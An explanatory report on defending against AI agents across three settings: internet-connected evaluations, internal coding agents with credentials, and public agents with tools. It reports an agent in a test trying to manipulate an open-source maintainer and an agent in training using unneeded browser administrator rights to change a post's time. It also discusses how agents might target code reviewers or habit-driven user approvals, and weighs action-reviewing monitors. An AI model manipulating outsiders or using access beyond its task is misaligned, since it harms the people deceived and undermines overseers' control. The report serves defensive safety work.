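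When a test doesn't need the internet, the best first safeguard is a connection check before every run, which takes much less work than hardening the software. Anthropic advises evaluators to allow only the connection to the model and to keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox.

When the test does need the internet, a connection check can't help, and the money should go to monitoring that checks actions against the task's limits and can block them before they happen. Anthropic says that, for its unreleased models, it will work with evaluators to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that exceed those limits. If they can't, redesigning the test to work without live access may be the cheapest defence.

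Training the developer's own operators would do little here because the people most exposed are outsiders, such as the open-source maintainer an agent tried to manipulate in AISI's test. These outsiders don't know a test is under way, and the developer can't choose or train them.

#### An internal coding agent with credentials

A coding agent has legitimate access to some of the developer's systems, so its easiest channel is likely to be a permission that it has but doesn't need. OpenAI gives a small example from training. An agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrator rights and used them to change the time. It received a reward for this, which could have made similar behaviour more likely later.

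CISA's testers often found excess permissions too. Anthropic wrote that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional ways of controlling and monitoring access. In 2026 the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. These accounts make the ranking plausible, but none measures how often an internal agent misuses a permission or how that compares with how often one persuades a reviewer.

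Cutting permissions comes first because it helps whether the agent is malicious, mistaken or under an outsider's control. An agent fixing a web page doesn't need to read the keys to a training cluster. An agent's access should also end when its task does, so that permissions from old tasks don't build up in one account.

As an agent's permissions shrink, reviewers become the next target. An agent with no direct access to an important system may still be able to propose changes to that system's code, and the XZ Utils attack shows how much a good record can help a harmful change get through. Anthropic automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. A person should also check the few changes that could widen an agent's own access, using evidence other than the agent's explanation.

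#### A public agent with tools

A public agent works for many people, and each can give it access to their files and accounts. If each of a million users had a one in 100,000 chance of approving something seriously harmful, the chance that at least one would do so would be above 99.99%. The agent might not have to persuade anyone, because users who see dozens of requests may approve them out of habit. Outsiders can also deceive the agent, as in the tests of AI gatekeepers.

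This makes users look like the easiest channel to exploit, but persuading a user usually gains less than persuading someone at the developer. A persuaded user gives access to one person's accounts, while a persuaded operator might open a route for every copy of the model. Public agents also run with safeguards that the testers in the 2026 incidents had switched off. Confidence in this ranking is low because there is hardly any evidence on how often users of public agents approve harmful actions.

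The most promising safeguard to add first is a separate system that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI offers one in its coding product, where a second model examines actions that need extra permissions and either blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the Hugging Face runs that OpenAI tried it on. Those actions were part of a hacking campaign, however, and a harmful request in the middle of ordinary office work may be harder to recognise. The reviewer should block the most dangerous actions without asking, because the user might approve them out of habit.
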